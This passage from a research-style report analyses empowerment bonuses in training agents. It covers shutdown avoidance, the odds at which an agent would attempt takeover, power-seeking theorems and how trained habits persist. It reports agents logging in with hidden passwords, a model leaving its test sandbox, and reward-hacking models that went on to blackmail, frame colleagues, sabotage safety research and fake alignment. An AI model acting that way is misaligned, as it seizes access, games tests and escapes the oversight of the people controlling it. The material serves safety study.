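Territory is a poor source of empowerment because each extra bit requires doubling the number of cells within reach. Devices are a much better source. If an agent can set a switch on or off independently of its other switches and see the result, that switch adds 1 bit, however many switches the agent already controls. Twenty such switches have about a million possible settings, or 20 bits.

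This assumes that the agent can set all the switches within its lookahead. An agent that flips at most one switch per action can change only five in five actions. The table compares this agent with one that can set every switch with a single command.

| Switches | Empowerment when flipping up to five, one at a time (bits) | Empowerment with one command for all (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.0 | 5 |
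| 20 | 14.4 | 20 |
| 100 | 26.2 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 42.9 | 1,000 |

The first agent gains less and less from extra switches. The second gains a full bit from each, until it reaches the limit set by its sensors or by the number of commands it can write. A 100-character command could carry at most 475 bits, so the last figure in the table requires longer commands. The second agent also needs a lookahead of only 1.

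A fixed weight can therefore have a larger effect as an agent gains access to more devices. At β = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, each extra bit of empowerment is worth 1 point over the agent's future. If an agent would lose 5.93 bits by being shut down, a 20-point penalty for blocking the off-switch is enough to deter it. If the same agent later runs 100 independent devices, it would lose 100 points by being shut down, and the penalty no longer deters it.

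The agent can collect these bits without roaming. Belikov notes that an agent rewarded this way could stay in a small area with many states to switch between. A control panel is one such area, and if it controls only lamps, the agent might settle for it. The agent would have a reason to take over power stations if they were easier to reach, or if it already had the lamps and was still below both ceilings.

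### Measuring the control of language-model agents

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2026) measures something close to empowerment in agents that browse websites and use software tools. This quantity, effective empowerment, is the average information that an agent's next action carries about the state at a random later time. It is defined using the true state of the world instead of the sensor reading, to capture the agent's real influence.

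Effective empowerment depends on what the agent actually does. It can't exceed the uncertainty about the agent's next action, so an agent that always does the same thing in a given situation scores zero there, even if it could do many other things. Garg and colleagues describe their method as the first to estimate maximum empowerment from unlabeled recorded data alone.

To estimate effective empowerment from transcripts, Song and colleagues trained neural networks to pick out, from a batch of texts, the one the agent saw later. The networks did this once using only the current text and once using the action as well. The estimate is the average improvement from knowing the action. The networks first convert each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so two descriptions of the same situation can count as the same state.

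In text versions of a grid world and the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between rods, the estimates ranked states in much the same order as direct calculations, with rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94. In the grid world, effective empowerment was lowest when immovable boxes shut the agent in, higher when there was a way out, and highest when the agent could push the boxes. Removing the instruction to reason step by step reduced effective empowerment from 0.19 bits to 0.01 in the grid world and from 0.29 to 0.09 in the puzzle.

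They then tested four models, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B, in WebArena, a set of realistic websites with tasks such as finding a product's price range. On three of the four sites, models with higher effective empowerment tended to earn more task reward, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. The shopping site showed no such relationship, possibly because the models struggled to reason about prices rather than to navigate. Across all 16 combinations of model and site, the correlation was only 0.39. This was higher than for simpler measures, such as the variety of pages visited, but it only modestly supports treating empowerment as a measure of general ability.

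Some behaviour raised a model's estimated empowerment without helping it complete its task. In a customer-service test where almost every attempt failed, smaller models scored higher than larger ones because they invented invalid commands and received a variety of error messages. On WebArena's copy of Reddit, Qwen left the test environment for outside websites, often the real Reddit, in about 40 per cent of its attempts. This raised its estimated empowerment while it failed at its tasks. Song and colleagues call this "jailbreaking" and attribute it to confusion between the copy and the real site. A bonus based on the same estimate could have rewarded the model for leaving.

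The most relevant high scores came from logging in. In a modified version of the shopping site's administration pages, agents had to find a username and password on a hidden page, and they received no reward for logging in. GPT-4o, with a memory of one previous step, logged in successfully in 137 of 182 attempts. Typing valid login details scored 0.27 bits on average, against −0.09 for invalid ones. The negative figure reflects estimation error, since true mutual information can't be below zero. The difference was clear for passwords but not statistically significant for usernames. The researchers suggest using such scores to detect when an agent gains more access than people intended.

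Song and colleagues measured the agents' empowerment but did not reward them for it. They note that a high score doesn't necessarily mean an agent is seeking power, and that the measure misses influence over other agents' beliefs and decisions. They suggest using it as a training objective in future work, but warn that this could encourage agents to game the measure or explore unsafely. The login result illustrates the risk of unsafe exploration, since an agent trained with this objective would have a reason to look for passwords even when its task didn't require them.

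### When the pursuit of power predicts behaviour

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, asks when an agent's reason to seek power is strong enough to predict what it will do. He considers an agent that faces a series of choices and chance events leading to a final outcome. We don't know which outcomes the agent wants, so he treats its preferences as random, with no bias towards any outcome. He defines a position as giving the agent more power if it lets the agent bring about a wider range of probabilities for the outcomes.

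Such an agent is more likely to choose a position that offers everything another does and something more. If the position is better in every way, as one with extra money might be, the agent is almost certain to choose it and would give something up or take some risk to do so. Survival fits this pattern, since a living agent could usually get the same result as a dead one by doing nothing.

But most real choices involve giving something up. Suppose an agent faces ten possible outcomes. In one position, it can rule out any one of them and leave the other nine equally likely. In another, it can give any one outcome a probability of 1/4, which leaves 1/12 for each of the rest. An agent that only wants to avoid one outcome prefers the first position, where it can rule that outcome out, while an agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second, where its chance is 1/4 instead of 1/9. Tarsney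 uses this kind of example to prove that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will tend to choose.

The problem disappears if an agent can gain absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Whatever the agent wants, no other option would have higher expected value, and nearly absolute power is almost as attractive. Tarsney therefore concludes that the tendency to seek power is a better predictor of behaviour for agents with a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, unless they already expect a very good outcome or would lose a lot by trying. Where many parties limit one another, and seeking power is risky or rules out other things an agent values, the tendency may be of little use for predicting what the agent will do.

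An empowerment bonus changes this argument because it assigns a value to every position, including the two that Tarsney's argument leaves unranked. If the agent can see which outcome occurs, its empowerment is 0.152 bits when it can rule one outcome out and 0.133 bits when it can favour one. The bonus therefore slightly favours the first position, but the agent's choice also depends on the task.

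The prospect of nearly absolute power has a more limited effect on the bonus than on an ordinary goal, because of the two ceilings. Suppose an agent cares only about the bonus and can attempt to take control of everything within its reach. If it fails, people will shut it down permanently. Ignoring the time the attempt takes, the agent gains by trying if

chance of success > present empowerment / empowerment after success

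An agent with 5.93 bits of empowerment and a ceiling of 11.61 needs a 51 per cent chance of success for an attempt to gain more control to be worthwhile. If it could gain control of 100 devices with a single command, it would need only a 6 per cent chance. An agent already at its ceiling would gain nothing from more control as such, but it might still have reason to seek security. If it faced a 1 per cent risk of shutdown at each step, and success would remove that risk, it would need about a 50 per cent chance at γ = 0.99. All these thresholds rise if the agent would lose a task reward by failing.

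Greater capability can therefore improve the agent's chance of taking control and increase the number of devices it could use afterwards. An agent that leaves people in control because an attempt to take over would probably fail may try once its abilities improve, even if the bonus and its weight stay the same. Tests on a weaker version would not show this change in behaviour.

Tarsney allows that an agent can seek power without taking it from others. In his example, friends ordering a pizza are all so deferential that any one of them could choose the toppings, so each has absolute power over the order. But if agents want different things and won't defer, one can be sure of getting its way only if the others can't prevent it. Tarsney also notes that an agent might be averse to seeking power, and he doesn't argue that the goals of real AI systems will resemble random ones.

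### Use in current frontier systems

No known public report describes a frontier AI system trained with an empowerment bonus. This is weak evidence that no such system exists, because developers don't disclose all the rewards they use.

*Learning to Zoom Efficiently with a Contrastive Curriculum* (2026) states that empowerment can't be applied directly to large language models, because developers train them without a model of how an environment responds to actions. Song and colleagues' estimator may avoid this problem because it learns from recorded interactions, but they haven't used it for training.

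Researchers train language models with intrinsic rewards other than empowerment. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes rewards for novelty and a method whose only reward is the model's certainty about its own answers. It warns that a model can raise some novelty scores by writing incoherent text. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) alternates between training agents on tasks and rewarding them for how much of an environment they explore, which also improved their task performance. That reward depends on what an agent has already explored, whereas empowerment depends on what it could do next. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* comes closest to using an empowerment bonus, but it trains agents to increase the empowerment of the person using the model rather than their own.

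AI agents took several unauthorised actions in 2026. These incidents show what capable agents can do, but not what an empowerment bonus causes, because none of the agents is known to have had one.

If developers adopted such a bonus, they might use it only at the start of training. *Learning to Zoom Efficiently with a Contrastive Curriculum* describes intrinsic rewards as a possible replacement for the worked examples that usually begin a model's training on a task. Later stages would use only external rewards. The finished model would no longer receive the bonus, but the bonus would have shaped its first habits.

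## Whether a bonus used in training becomes a goal of the trained agent

The calculations so far treat the agent as maximising its task reward plus its bonus, but a trained network may not do that. Training makes the network more likely to act in ways that earned reward. After training, it usually receives no reward, and its behaviour depends on the weights that training produced.

Suppose a delivery robot can reach a loading bay by two equally long routes, one through open rooms and one through a small storeroom. During training it receives an empowerment bonus, so it learns to take the open route. The designers then remove the bonus, but the robot still avoids the storeroom, although doing so no longer increases its reward. It may have learned a habit, such as turning away from narrow doorways, or an aim, such as keeping many places within reach. A robot with only the habit would do little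 more than take the open route. If it had the aim and could plan, then in a building it had never seen it might also prop doors open or keep a technician away from its off-switch.

We can't tell from good behaviour in training which of these the robot has learned. A post from Redwood Research on its "behavioral selection model" points out that an agent that wants reward, one with a collection of habits and one with an almost arbitrary long-term goal can all score highly in training. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* adds that agents that behave identically in training can behave very differently in deployment if their motives differ.

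### What the bonus reinforces

In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alexander Turner argues that a trained agent will not necessarily have reward as a goal. He gives the example of a robot that is rewarded when a person presses a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The reward strengthens the computations that led the robot to recognise the rubbish and pick it up. The robot may later work out what the button does, but that gives it no reason to seize the button, because training never strengthened a tendency to seek button presses. Turner compares this to evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes without making that their main aim.

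If Turner is right, a robot trained with an empowerment bonus need not pursue a high empowerment score, but it might still seek power. He expects that before an agent pursues reward itself, it will pursue something that accompanied reward in the past. For the rubbish robot, that might be a clean floor. A robot trained with an empowerment bonus might pursue open rooms, useful tools or freedom from interference, all of which increase its power in the broad sense.

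*Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) describes an agent trained to maximise empowerment in Crafter, a simple survival game. The agent learned to collect many materials, make tools, and kill or dodge enemies, so it practised gathering resources and defending itself while being rewarded for empowerment.

Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, describes how agents rewarded only for completing tasks might learn to prioritise staying alive and gaining resources, because doing so helped them succeed in training. He calls this scenario implausibly specific and offers it as an illustration. With an empowerment bonus, the designers build in the link between options and reward, so it doesn't have to arise by chance.

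Turner limits his essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which directly make rewarded actions more likely. *When is reward ever the optimization target* records the writer Gwern's objection that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do optimise for reward. Some agents, such as those in Salge and colleagues' block world, also pursue empowerment literally. Designers can remove that motive by deleting a line of code. This is harder with networks that have learned from the bonus, because they have no such line.

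### What task training erases

Designers can reduce the bonus to zero during training, as Garg and colleagues did, and continue training on the task alone. Whether task training then erases the robot's habit depends mainly on whether the habit costs it any task reward. Suppose the robot takes the open route with probability p, and a single adjustable number x sets p through the formula p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). A basic policy-gradient method changes x, on average, in proportion to

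p(1 − p)(R_open − R_closed)

where R_open and R_closed are the task rewards for the two routes. If the routes are equally good, this is zero, so on average task training leaves the habit as it was. If the storeroom route earns 1 point more, training pushes the robot towards it, but the size of the push depends on p. It is 0.25 when the robot takes each route half the time, and only 0.001 when it takes the open route 99.9 per cent of the time, because it hardly ever tries the storeroom. Designers should therefore fade the bonus early, while the agent still tries both routes.

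Prasad (2026), in *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder-Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested what behaviour remains after designers remove a reward. Prasad first trained agents in small grid worlds with extra rewards or penalties that produced behaviour resembling psychological disorders, such as addiction and anxiety. Prasad then continued training with or without these extra rewards or penalties, in five runs each.

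| Extra term | Behaviour | Term kept | Term removed | Ordinary agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus for being on a "drug" tile | Time on the tile | 0.68 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Bonus for returning to a checkpoint | Rate of checking | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Penalty when a threat is in view | Choosing the better but riskier goal | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.73 |
| Cost of moving forward | Share of forward moves | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.81 |

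The agents lost the behaviour that the two bonuses had taught, but avoidance mostly persisted. According to Prasad, it persisted because an agent on the safe route keeps getting an acceptable reward and never discovers that the other route is now harmless. Rewarding the agents for taking the avoided route failed because they never took it and so never received the reward. Prasad succeeded only by penalising the safe route and gradually reducing that penalty to zero. With the penalty gone, the agents chose the riskier goal 93 per cent of the time.

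These results partly support the defenders of an empowerment bonus. An agent collects the bonus by being in open places, so it will notice there when the bonus stops, as the agents on the drug tile did. But those agents had been giving up their goal to stay on the tile, so they left to earn the task reward once the bonus ended. A robot choosing between two equally good routes would earn no extra task reward by switching. Rifel's proposed safety method, which penalises moves into states of low empowerment most heavily early in training, looks more like the anxiety experiment. A robot that learned from this penalty to avoid technicians might keep avoiding them, since it would seldom meet one and find out that the penalty had ended.

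Another of Prasad's results suggests that short-sightedness can also persist. Agents trained with a low discount factor still chose a small, nearby reward over a larger, distant one after Prasad restored the normal discount factor. If that holds more widely, designers could limit an agent's planning horizon early in training and keep some of the benefit after removing the limit, though the agent would perform worse.

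Stored experience can also preserve old behaviour. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) studied networks that first learned a rule of conduct from humans, then trained in a "sandbox" that rewarded only task completion. In one setting, 500 generations in the sandbox raised the networks' probability of breaking the rule from below 0.007 to 0.999. But for a network that kept training on all its earlier experience, the probability was at most 0.0001. If an agent's stored experience includes the old bonuses, they will continue to affect its training even after β is set to zero for new experience. Designers would also have to recalculate the stored rewards.

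*Alignment by Socialization* also reversed the order, with 2,000 generations in the sandbox followed by 20,000 with humans. A network that kept all its experience still broke the rule about 10 per cent of the time after both stages. Early training can therefore have lasting effects even when later training is ten times as long, at least if the agent keeps learning from its old experience.

*Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* comes closest to testing this for empowerment itself. The researchers trained agents first on empowerment alone and then on task reward alone. For two of the simpler learning methods, they ran the second stage separately for every possible goal, which took 835 runs per method. Agents using these methods learned their tasks faster if they had trained on empowerment first. So did agents using DQN, a form of Q-learning, which also ended with better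 performance. Empowerment training made no clear difference to agents using PPO, a more advanced policy-gradient method. Training on empowerment first evidently didn't stop agents from learning their tasks.

However, the researchers measured only task performance, so they would not have noticed a leftover preference between two equally good routes. *Exploratory Memory-Augmented LLM Agent via Hybrid On- and Off-Policy Optimization* (2026) has the same limitation. Halving or doubling a language-model agent's intrinsic reward changed how quickly and steadily it learned but left its final performance similar, which doesn't show that the agents had the same habits. It is hard to find a published study that measures how an empowerment bonus still affects an agent's behavior after designers remove it.

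### Goals that fit the training equally well

If an aim does survive, it may become visible only in a new setting. In 2022, Langosco and colleagues trained agents on the video game *CoinRun*, rewarding them for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agents ignored it and ran to the end. They still played skilfully but pursued something that had only accompanied the reward. This result, called goal misgeneralisation, shows that an agent can learn the wrong goal from a correct reward, though the goal learned here did not involve seeking power.

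Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar try to close that gap in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, using *CoinRun* as the example. They consider every reward function for which the agent's behaviour in training would have been optimal and call these training-compatible goals. They then put the agent in an unfamiliar state where it can either shut down or carry on.

If the agent would choose shutdown under a compatible goal, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for another state that the agent can visit repeatedly gives a new goal. The new goal is also compatible with the training, because the agent visited neither state during training. Under the new goal, the agent does better by avoiding shutdown, because it can collect the larger reward many times. If n states can play this role, the agent avoids shutdown under at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible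 goals, which is at least half if n is 1 and at least 99 per cent if n is 99.

The result depends on six assumptions:

- The agent learns a goal during training.
- Training selects that goal at random from the compatible ones.
- The numbers of states and actions are finite.
- No reward is negative.
- The discount factor is high enough. For example, a state that the agent first reaches on its tenth step and can revisit every ten steps counts towards n only if γ is above about 0.93.
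- The agent can't get back from the new state to any state it visited in training.

The second assumption is probably the weakest, because networks don't acquire their goals at random. The last assumption excludes a robot that meets a technician in an unfamiliar room but can return to a familiar corridor. Tarsney objects that this theorem and similar ones rely on specific assumptions about agents' goals and circumstances, so they give only limited support to a general claim about power-seeking.

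The theorem also doesn't show that an empowerment bonus increases the risk. The fraction n/(n + 1) depends on the new situation and the discount factor, not on what the designers rewarded, so it would be the same with or without the bonus. The bonus could plausibly make training less random by favouring goals that value options, but the theorem doesn't cover that effect.

If training does produce such a goal, choosing a small β may not keep it small, because even a small bonus can dominate the early part of training. The limit B on how much task reward an agent will give up applies to the reward formula, and the trained agent may value options more or less than the formula specifies. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* gives a simple example in which slightly confusing means with ends in a reward function leads to very poor results when an agent optimises it. A small leftover preference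 for options could therefore matter in a capable agent, though only in environments this sensitive to such errors.

A sufficiently capable agent might also keep its goal through later training. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that an agent with a harmful goal might behave well while it expects supervisors to penalise bad behaviour. It would then earn high rewards, which would reinforce the goal. Further task training might therefore not remove such an agent's preference for power. But the argument concerns systems with roughly human-level general ability that already understand their training, not small agents whose habits came from a bonus.

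### Misbehaviour that spreads from cheating

A late 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic suggests that training can change more than the behaviour it rewards. They trained language models by reinforcement learning on programming tasks with flaws the models could exploit, and gave them hints about how to do so. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports that models that learned to cheat also sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share their trainers' aims, none of which was part of the programming tasks.

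Jose and Stastny reproduced the basic finding with Llama-3.3-70B, a publicly available model. They changed the tests for 103 programming problems so that correct solutions would fail. The model could still pass by stopping the program before the tests ran or by writing the expected answers into its code. A single pass of 24 training steps produced most of the effect they studied, and models that learned to cheat did so almost every time by the end.

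The researchers tested the models in unrelated situations. In one, a model could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system to monitor it. In another, a model working as a trading assistant could frame a colleague for breaking the rules, which would lead the firm to give the model a larger role. An automated auditor also tested for eight other kinds of misbehaviour. Over five runs, models that had learned to cheat averaged between 0.25 and 0.36 across these ten measures, where a higher score means more misbehaviour. Misbehaviour rose as cheating did, but it did not rise in runs where the model never learned to cheat.

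An empowerment bonus could conceivably have a similar effect. A model that gets a bonus for acquiring access on one kind of task might start acquiring it elsewhere, or become less cooperative in general. But unlike having options, cheating goes against what the task's designers want. A model that has read a lot about cheating may associate it with bad intentions, an association that walking through an open room doesn't have.

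Another of Jose and Stastny's results supports this explanation. When they told the model during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable, it still learned to cheat, but it misbehaved elsewhere about as little as models that had never cheated. MacDiarmid and colleagues had found the same, although a replication by Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from such instructions. If the explanation is right, the result applies poorly to a grid-world agent, which was not trained on text and has no concept that blocking an off-switch is wrong. It is more relevant to a language model that earns an empowerment bonus by finding passwords or evading supervision, because the model may well recognise those acts as misconduct.

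The timing of the explanation also matters. Jose and Stastny first trained models on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented cheating on tests as compatible with good behaviour. The models then spoke more favourably of cheating, but after learning to cheat they misbehaved more than the others, with scores between 0.37 and 0.55. Developers who use an empowerment bonus might therefore do better to explain its purpose in the instructions for each training task than in documents the model reads beforehand. No published study has tested either approach with an empowerment bonus.
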